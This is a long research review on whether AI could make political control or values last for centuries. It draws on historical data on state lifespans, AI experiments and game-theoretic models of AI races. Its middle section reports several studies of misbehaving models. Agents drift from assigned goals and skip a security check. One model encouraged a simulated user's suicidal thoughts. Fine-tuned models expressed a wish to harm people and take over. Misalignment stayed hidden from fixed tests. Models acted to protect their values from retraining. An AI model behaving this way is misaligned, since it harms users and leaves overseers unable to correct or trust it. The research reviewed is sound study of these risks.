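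The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that much of this research is less certain than it looks. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, such as soil, wealth and religion. If 100 towns form five clusters of similar towns, a study that treats them as 100 independent cases will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. Kelly generated artificial maps on which nearby places had similar numbers but the pattern was otherwise random. When he compared one such map with another, standard tests found strong relationships far too often. He then took 27 published studies and replaced the historical variable with this kind of noise. In most of the studies, the noise often explained present conditions better than the real history did.

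Kelly's critique means that even very high statistical significance is weak evidence that past institutions have lasting effects, unless the study accounts for the resemblance between neighbouring places. The critique doesn't rule out such effects. A study is more convincing if it also traces how an effect passed from one generation to the next.

Even the best of these results would be weak evidence about control. The Spanish officials who ran the mita wanted silver, and did not plan to make certain districts poorer two centuries after it ended. If the effect is real, it is an example of what MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence.

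### Would AI remove what brought past governments down?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability isn't strong evidence that stability will be impossible. They give four causes of past instability that might matter less in future: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete.

Foreign intervention destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns before an American fleet arrived in 1853 and prompted its government to rearm. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet communist party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. An AI official might be immune to such envy, but two countries with advanced AI could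 still go to war. Only a world government, or something nearly as extensive, would remove the threat from other countries.

An empire that removes its foreign enemies may still fail in other ways. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of agrarian states in which internal crises ended 30% of states and growing neighbours annexed the rest. All of the largest empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, collapsed from within.

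AI has a better chance of removing ageing and death as causes of change. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. This is compatible with Sandberg's four years, because Sandberg measured how long rulers stay in power, while Caplan asked what changes when a ruler who has survived every other threat finally dies. Stalin and Mao both died in office, and their successors soon abandoned important parts of their programmes. Ending ageing would therefore help the few rulers who are already secure much more than it would help the average dictator.

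New technology can change values by rewarding people who live differently. Agriculture brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks such changes have mattered more over long periods than random drift in values. He guesses that the difference between the average society in 10,000 BC and in AD 1000 would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. In his view, people became less egalitarian and more willing to own slaves partly because they had taken up farming, and this change in values was not what led them to farm.

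One reply to Garfinkel pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite similar crops and climate. Garfinkel accepts that such differences can be important and very persistent, and gives the example of Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East. He also suggests that random drift might matter more if selection became weaker, which Hanson thinks has already happened.

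If Garfinkel is right about the past, a ruler could prevent much of the change in values by halting technology, but AI would probably speed technology up first. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant coalition with loyal AI could survive this period, because no invention would favour its opponents' values enough to let them overpower it. The coalition's own members could still change their minds as their lives change, as the first farmers' descendants did.

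Internal rebellion is the cause that AI would affect most directly. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, many of them at the hands of other Romans. If the army and police were automated, a conspirator would have no soldiers to recruit. A ruler might still misjudge how safe he was. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which states are least stable when their leaders are at the height of their power, because political inequality has built up and a little dissatisfaction can then set off a sudden collapse. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model on, but Ciliberti similarly finds that empires lasting less than 300 years tend to stay near their maximum size until the end. These dangers would remain serious until AI had replaced everyone whose help a rebellion would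 need.

The list leaves out the cause that Elkins and colleagues emphasise, a head of government who breaks the rules he is supposed to follow. Vargas already headed the government when he discarded the constitution, and automated soldiers that obeyed him would only have made that easier.

### Choosing the right comparison

How much this history should count depends on whether a government run by AI is comparable to the states and constitutions in the data. Scheffer has given reasons for both answers. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), he says that modern technology and international cooperation may stabilise states, and that it is unclear whether present ones will follow the old pattern. But he told the University of Exeter that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to whatever destabilised states for millennia.

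People who treat history as a strong reason to expect erosion can point to its consistency. Scheffer found that the form of government made very little difference to how long a state survived. Rulers have always wanted to last, and many had new technology to help, but none came anywhere near the required level of risk. People who expect AI to break the pattern can answer that the records include no state that was free of rivals and run by loyal officials who never died.

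That answer is fair, but it makes the argument depend on removing nearly every cause at once. Suppose the four causes that Finnveden and colleagues list contribute equally to the 0.34% yearly risk for empires. If AI eliminated three of them and left the fourth unchanged, the half-life would rise from about 200 years to about 800. That would be remarkable by historical standards, but still more than a thousand times shorter than the argument requires.

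Over shorter periods, the choice of comparison matters much less. Even if AI made no difference, a dominant power that faced the usual risk for empires would have about a 71% chance of lasting a century and a 3% chance of lasting a millennium. History therefore gives little reason to doubt that a winner could keep power for a few generations, although the record of constitutions suggests that its rules might not last as long. History is also most relevant to the first few decades, when the winner would still depend on human soldiers, officials and successors and would face the same dangers as earlier governments.

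## Experiments on whether AI systems keep the values they are given

Disloyal officials and soldiers helped bring down many governments, and the argument for lock-in depends on AI systems serving more faithfully. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some models kept the goal or character they were given, some lost it under pressure, and others acquired new values that nobody intended. These new values may be the hardest outcome for the company with the constitution to deal with, because nobody would know to look for them.

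### Goals over long tasks

People usually give an AI agent its goal in a system prompt, a standing instruction it reads before everything else. To measure "goal drift", Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio companies, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated trading quarters, the agent received emails and news stories that criticised its strategy, but nobody told it to change its goal.

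The drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent spent on suitable stocks under pressure than without it. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2. Agents simply told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those simply told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

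In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing the opposite goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters on the opposite goal, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks it no longer needed. But its drift score was above 0.9 when the prompt simply told it to maximise profits, so how well it kept to a goal depended heavily on how firmly the goal was worded.

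Arike and colleagues suspect that agents drift mainly because they imitate their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the detour with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or part of one), the agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with gibberish, drift rose with the amount of gibberish. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but a later experiment supports it.

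Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave the investment test to newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had them take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which a hospital would treat its patients.

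The same habit can make a model too persistent. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Whether imitating the past preserves or undermines a goal therefore depends on how good the agent's record is. This supports the suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution should tell fresh copies of an AI only what they need to know, since a copy that read all of its predecessor's work might inherit the predecessor's mistakes.

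Much longer tasks can cause a more basic failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up. They are evidence about competence more than values, but a failure of either could cause an institution that depended on such agents to fail.

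### Instructions that conflict with training

An agent also has values from its training, which may conflict with its prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. One rule required the agent to save time by skipping a security check. The code included comments, apparently from colleagues or regulators, in favor of breaking the rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run. When the rule instead required the security check and the comments favored speed, the model hardly drifted from the rule.

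GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 likewise abandoned a rule to share users' data without anonymising it once the comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never abandoned privacy for usefulness. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, with ten runs for each condition. They also had to make the choices somewhat artificial to make them measurable.

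These results look like erosion of the values in the prompt. But the GPT and Haiku results also look like persistence of trained values, because the models returned to values that their developers had presumably tried to instil. Some models have also acted to protect their existing values from retraining, without anyone telling them to. A founder who wanted a constitution to last would therefore do better to train it into the AI than to put it in a prompt. But outsiders could exploit trained values. For example, someone who could edit the code might invent a security problem to make the agent disobey its owner.

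### Character in long conversations

Developers train models to play a helpful assistant, and long conversations can weaken this character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift inside three open-weight models. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models played characters such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and used it to derive a scale of how close a model was to its normal assistant character. They had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it when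 users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

This drift doesn't accumulate the way Hanson describes for cultures, where each change starts from the last. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that had drifted while discussing its own consciousness would probably move back if the user asked for help with a spreadsheet. A long conversation can still take a model far from its usual character, because each user message builds on what came before.

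Lu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They kept the models' internal activity within its normal range on the assistant scale while users tried to get harmful answers by giving the models dangerous characters to play. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. This is modest evidence for the assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* that developers will eventually be able to monitor and stabilise an AI from the inside. But the method stabilises a model's general manner, and a model could stay calm and helpful while misreading its constitution.

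### Training that changes more than its designers intend

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also expressed a desire to harm people and take over the world when asked unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the model had apparently learned something about what kind of character it was.

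How common this is depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models by asking them to complete sentences. One sentence was about the speaker's reaction to a betrayal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun.

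Only two of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both training runs, and both were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three more became misaligned in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, including a newer Qwen model with nearly 400 billion parameters. Greater size therefore doesn't seem to protect a model's values from narrow training, and may make them easier to change.

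Developers can sometimes preserve a model's values by stopping training early. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being trained. This works only if the developer tests for changes in values while training the model for something else.

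Later training can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour to try to repair it. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. An institution that checked its AI systems with a fixed list of questions might approve such a model.

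### From one model to its successor

Values can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and threw out any reply that contained anything else. A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers often came to prefer the same animal. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model.

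This is unlikely to happen between generations that developers train from scratch, because it requires a common starting point. It is a more serious problem for an institution that runs many copies of one stored original, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. If one copy changed, the data it produced could pass the change to other copies that learned from it, and a filter for suspicious content might miss it.

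*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the effect is fragile. Its main experiments used a small Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure dropped to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small addition to them.

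Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, but they couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found it, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes OpenAI's service as training all the weights. If so, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Developers also change their models' values on purpose. OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in May 2024 and had revised it at least five times by the end of 2025. The February 2025 revision put more emphasis on intellectual freedom, and one that December added principles for users under 18. Anthropic's May 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January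 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document, in which it explains the reasoning behind Claude's values and says it expects to revise the document again.

Even if training worked perfectly, successive models would have different values because their developers had changed the text specifying those values. This isn't necessarily value drift, since the original drafters may have wanted later versions to improve on theirs. Neither company has tried to keep its text fixed, so the changes tell us little about whether a company could. They do show how quickly the people in charge find reasons to amend a document when they are free to.

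### Conventions and cooperation in groups

An institution would contain many AI systems, and they might develop norms together that none of them had alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired off members of a group of 24 identical agents. Both agents in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent had a memory of only its last five encounters and no information that it belonged to a group. Even so, with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the 15th round and, if left alone, kept it indefinitely.

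Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letters. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of their conventions without outside pressure. Some letters were much harder to dislodge than others, and groups developed preferences between letters even when individual agents had none. Testing AI officials separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only when they work together.

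A letter is a poor stand-in for a moral value because the agents had no reason to care which letter won. They were also easy to convert because, after five encounters with the rival letter, an agent had no record that its group had ever used another. An AI trained to uphold a constitution would at least still have the constitution. The experiment is better evidence that a stable norm can be vulnerable to a small, determined minority, and that its stability alone doesn't show how vulnerable it is.

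Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added selection between generations. Twelve agents each began with ten units of a resource and took turns donating to each other. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so all the agents could become richer by giving, but each could gain at the others' expense by giving nothing. Donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

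Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate and found increasingly elaborate ways to punish those who didn't contribute. They ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Groups of GPT-4o agents became less trusting over time and ended up poorest. Since every group played by the same rules, the models' original dispositions evidently still mattered after ten generations of selection. But selection could change only the agents' strategies, because every newcomer came from the same unchanged model, whereas competition between developers could also replace the models.

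Groups built from the same model also turned out differently from one run to the next, and Vallinder and Hughes suggest the differences may depend on the strategies the first generation happened to choose. This is a small-scale version of MacAskill's persistent path-dependence, in which the first generation may have influenced all the later ones without planning to.

### Feedback between models and their users

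The people who oversee an AI may also get their opinions from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each have some evidence about a question and consult the same AI. The AI learns from their opinions and reports a combined view. Each person treats this view as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own opinion. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

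In the model, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If there are *N* − 1 people, the group becomes permanently convinced of something false when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product of the group size and the two weights is 0.64, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If both weights rise to 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the group settles on a false answer even though its members keep collecting accurate evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large population wouldn't automatically cross the threshold. The model leaves out people who check facts elsewhere.

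They simulated the same process with 100 copies of a small GPT model, which discussed controversial topics with an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On one topic, opinions began in two opposing camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. They also examined real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases the range grew over time. The data on real users are the only evidence from outside a simulation, but the drops might have occurred because a new version attracted different users or encouraged people to use it for different tasks.

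If this feedback is strong, it could make a set of values last without anyone enforcing them. It wouldn't favour the developer's values in particular, because the AI in the model has no opinion. A developer could train the AI to have one, and people who trusted the AI might adopt it. They would then have less reason to amend the constitution, but there would also be fewer overseers who could notice a mistake in it.

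### From hours to centuries

The table sorts the main results and shows how long each test lasted.

| Test | Length | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Newer agents under pressure (Menon and colleagues) | 30 simulated quarters | Persistence |
| Newer agents that take over from one that has drifted (Menon and colleagues) | 10 more quarters | Erosion in most models |
| Rules that conflict with training (Saebo and colleagues) | 12 tasks | Erosion of rules, persistence of some trained values |
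| Character in conversation (Lu and colleagues) | Up to 15 turns | Erosion on some subjects |
| Training on insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | About 40 training steps | Unintended change in some large models |
| Training on another model's numbers (Nief and colleagues) | One transfer | Unintended change, but fragile |
| Conventions facing a committed minority (Ashery and colleagues) | About 30 rounds for most models | Persistence up to a threshold, then erosion |
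| Cooperation under selection (Vallinder and Hughes) | 10 generations | Persistence of differences between models |
| Opinions shared through an AI (Qiu and colleagues) | 200 rounds | Unintended change that then persists |

Even the most encouraging result can't rule out a yearly risk of drift high enough that the values would probably not last over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, each covering ten simulated quarters after the detour, for a total of 600 simulated years. If simulated years were as informative as real ones, 600 years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 0.5% a year, which is about the rate at which pre-modern states ended. To show that the risk was low enough for an even chance of lasting a million years, the model would need about 4.3 million simulated years without a failure, or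 1.7 million such runs.

Running the simulation more times wouldn't settle whether an AI would keep its values for centuries, because every run would test much the same situation. Over that time, the AI would meet inventions and arguments that nobody had put in the simulation. If all its copies shared a weakness, they could pass every test and later fail at the same time.

The failures are weak evidence against lasting stability too. The experimenters did not reset the agents to a tested state or have a panel of copies review their decisions, the main safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. Developers generally want to be able to correct and retrain their models, so they have had little reason to make values permanent. The results also go out of date quickly. Within a year, the drift that Arike and colleagues found under pressure had almost disappeared in the newer models that Menon and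 colleagues tested.

A better test would examine the decisions of a whole institution, with and without those safeguards, over many generations in which each AI helps to train and approve the next. The most useful measurement would be how the total change grows. As with drifting cultures, random changes would add up slowly, regular correction would keep the total small, and changes that all went in the same direction would add up much faster. An experimenter could distinguish these patterns without waiting centuries.

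The test would also need a way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no agreed standard for this. A military AI that changes its priorities because of new intelligence may still be following its orders. As one solution, the drafters of a constitution could decide several hundred unfamiliar cases in advance and keep their rulings secret. Later generations of AI would then judge the same cases, including some where new facts should change the answer.

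Finally, researchers should try to change a model's values deliberately. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse a refusal that a model's constitution requires, and how much general ability the model loses as a result. It predicts that models will become harder to steer as they become more capable and more aware of their situation. If both measures rose steadily from one generation of models to the next, that would be much stronger evidence that AI could make values last than seeing a model behave well for another month in a simulated investment fund.

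## How the durability of control changes the value of winning

Nobody yet knows how long a winner's say would last, so companies and governments have to guess when they decide how much to risk for it. Suppose control of transformative AI is worth the same amount to its holder in every year that it lasts. The value of winning is then proportional to

1 / (discount rate + hazard rate)

The discount rate is how much less someone values a benefit for each year of waiting, and the hazard rate is again the yearly chance of losing control. If both are 3%, winning is worth about 17 times the benefit of a single year. Cutting the hazard rate to zero roughly doubles that, to 33 times. For someone who doesn't discount at all and looks a million years ahead, the same cut multiplies the value of winning by about 30,000.

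| Hazard per year | Value in years of benefit, discounting at 3% | Value in years of benefit, no discounting, over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 | 33 |
| 0.34% (past empires) | 30 | about 290 |
| 0.00007% | 33 | about 720,000 |
| Zero | 33 | 1,000,000 |

Someone who discounts future benefits at 3% a year would get 90% of the value of permanent control from a regime no more durable than an ordinary empire. AI that could keep a regime in power for a million years would add little value for them. Most investors are probably in this position, and so are politicians who mainly want to win the next election. Durability matters far more to people with long-term ideological aims, such as a party that believes it has a historic mission, or a philosopher who thinks people in the distant future count as much as people today.

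Even a small chance of permanence greatly raises the value of winning for those people. If they give it a 1% chance and otherwise expect a hazard of 3%, winning is worth about 10,000 years of benefit to them, 300 times as much as without that chance. For someone who discounts at 3%, the same chance raises the value by only 1%.

The formula leaves out changes in the yearly benefit, which might grow as the winner settled other star systems or shrink once a ruler had everything he wanted. It should also count only the difference winning makes, which would be small if all the likely winners ended up with the same values.

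### Lasting control and exclusive control

A settlement can last without belonging to one side, and one side can have a monopoly that soon ends.

| | Several parties share control | One party has it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Rival powers divide the stars, or bind their AI systems to a treaty | A world government enforces its founders' constitution indefinitely |
| Temporary | Competing companies influence how people use AI for a few years | One country has the only superintelligence until others catch up |

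A positional good is something whose value to one party depends on having more of it than others, so not everyone can gain. Control is a positional good under either a temporary or a permanent monopoly, but the stakes are much higher if the monopoly is permanent, because the losers can't wait for it to end. Lasting control is much less positional if several parties share it, because each can have enough resources to do most of what it wants.

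The parties might still compete over the size of their shares. If a division of resources will last a million years, an extra 1% is worth as much as 10,000 years of controlling everything, at least to someone who values the future as much as the present and wants as much as possible. Durability could therefore make a deal harder to negotiate. And a ruler who mainly wants to be more powerful than his rivals would treat even an enormous share as a defeat if a rival's was larger.

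For most other goals, sharing compares well with racing. Suppose two equally matched rivals can either take half of the world's resources each or race for all of them, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. On average, each can expect 40% of the resources from the race and 50% from the deal. If both the winner's control and the deal last a thousand times longer, both options become a thousand times more valuable and the deal is still better. So a lasting prize doesn't by itself justify a race, but the rivals need to be able to trust the deal.

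### War before the balance shifts

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the indivisibility of a prize doesn't explain why states fight over it. Suppose two equally strong states want the same indivisible territory, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. Each expects 40% of the value from fighting but 50% from a coin toss, so both should prefer the toss. But whoever loses the toss can still fight. On this account, exclusive control of AI would lead to war only if the rivals couldn't commit to a peaceful way of deciding who got it, or of sharing it.

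Changes in power make commitment harder. In Powell's model, two states divide a benefit every year. One of them is rising: its chance of winning a war is *p* this year and *p* + Δ from next year on. A war gives the winner everything but destroys a fraction *d* of it. The rising state would like to pay its rival not to attack now, but once it is stronger it can refuse to keep paying. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one fights immediately whenever

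Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

For example, suppose the rising state's chance of victory will go from 50% to 90%, and war destroys 20% of the benefit. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 40% of the benefit every year. If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit this year and 28% a year afterwards, because the rising state won't accept less than the 72% it could expect from a war. The declining state therefore prefers to fight if it discounts the future by less than 20% a year.

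Powell assumes that the shift in power is permanent. If the two states became equal again after some years, the declining state would have more reason to wait, since it could then keep 60% of the benefit. With a discount rate of 3%, it would fight only if it expected to be weaker for at least about 39 years. A government that expected to copy its rival's AI within a decade would do better to accept being behind than to fight.

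That calculation assumes the leader will let its advantage lapse. But a leader that expects to be overtaken is itself a declining state, and might attack while it is still ahead. The belief that leads are temporary can therefore reassure the follower while making the leader more dangerous. In 1953, President Eisenhower considered whether the United States should go to war before the Soviet Union acquired a large nuclear force, but he did not start one. According to Powell, Eisenhower seems to have thought deterrence would work, but worried that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship.

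Nuclear weapons seem to make preventive war irrational in this model. Δ can't be more than 1, so the condition can never hold if war would destroy over half of what the states are competing for. However, Powell also assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift, which gives the stronger state a reason to keep offering its rival something. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to win with almost no destruction, and so offer nothing. A patient follower who expected that might prefer to fight first, even if war would destroy 60% of everything, as long as it had an even chance of winning. It would then expect 20% a year instead of nothing.

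Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage, and could then break any treaty it had signed. The obvious remedy is for the leader to convince others that it wouldn't abuse its position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this, and find two main difficulties. A penalty large enough to deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to ignore the penalty. A government's intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones develop new aims.

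Those changes in intention are a form of value drift, and they make lasting power more frightening to rivals, because a promise of restraint has to last as long as the power to break it. Patell and Guest point out that if rivals expect to catch up in ten years, the promise only has to hold until then, but if they expect the advantage to be permanent, they have to trust governments that don't exist yet. One of Patell and Guest's proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. AI could lock in a winner's values, but it might then also make the winner's promises believable, if outsiders could check what it had actually learned.

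It is doubtful that any of this would lead to war. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large and rapid shifts in economic power have been extremely rare, so there are few cases to learn from. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They think the risk would be higher if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

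Sabotage is a less drastic option. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks sole dominance through AI, and think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. This objection is especially strong if what matters is whether a lead will last, because spies can't observe that in advance.

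### Giving up safety to come first

Rivals who never consider war might still take risks with their own AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

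A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win but makes its AI more dangerous if it wins. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table uses µ = 1.

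| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Information about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 56% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each learns both teams' capabilities. Public rankings of AI models provide some of this information.

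Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss how long the winner's control lasts, but it would affect enmity (*e*). A team might consider the world worthless while a rival is in control but fine afterwards, and expect an AI disaster to be permanent. For that team, *e* is 1 if the rival's control would also be permanent. If the rival would instead have a 3% chance of losing control each year, *e* falls to 0.5 for a team that discounts the future at 3% a year, and to about 0.00003 for one that doesn't discount and looks a million years ahead. With five such teams, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60% if they discount, and to zero if they don't.

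As the value formula suggests, people with long-term aims have more to gain from permanent control, but they also have more to lose from a permanent disaster. In this model, a 10% chance that a rival's control would be permanent gives them an enmity of only about 0.1. At that level, even with five teams competing, none would sacrifice any safety when µ is 1. A small chance of permanence can therefore make control extremely valuable without making it worth a large risk of disaster. The danger comes mainly from people who are fairly confident that control would last, or who don't believe that reducing safety is dangerous.

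Teams might also race when they expect racing to leave everyone worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which leading has a negative expected value but following is worse still. If leading is worth −10 and following −50, each player races even though both would prefer that nobody did. Durability could affect the value of following, because being second for ten years is a much smaller loss than being second for ever.

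### What leaders have said

American AI executives and officials have often talked about winning but have rarely said how long a victory would last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the question in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay supporting limits on chip sales to China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his prediction that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least temporarily. Amodei thought it unclear whether this lead would last, but he wrote that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

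Anthropic has since described the US lead as easy to lose. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

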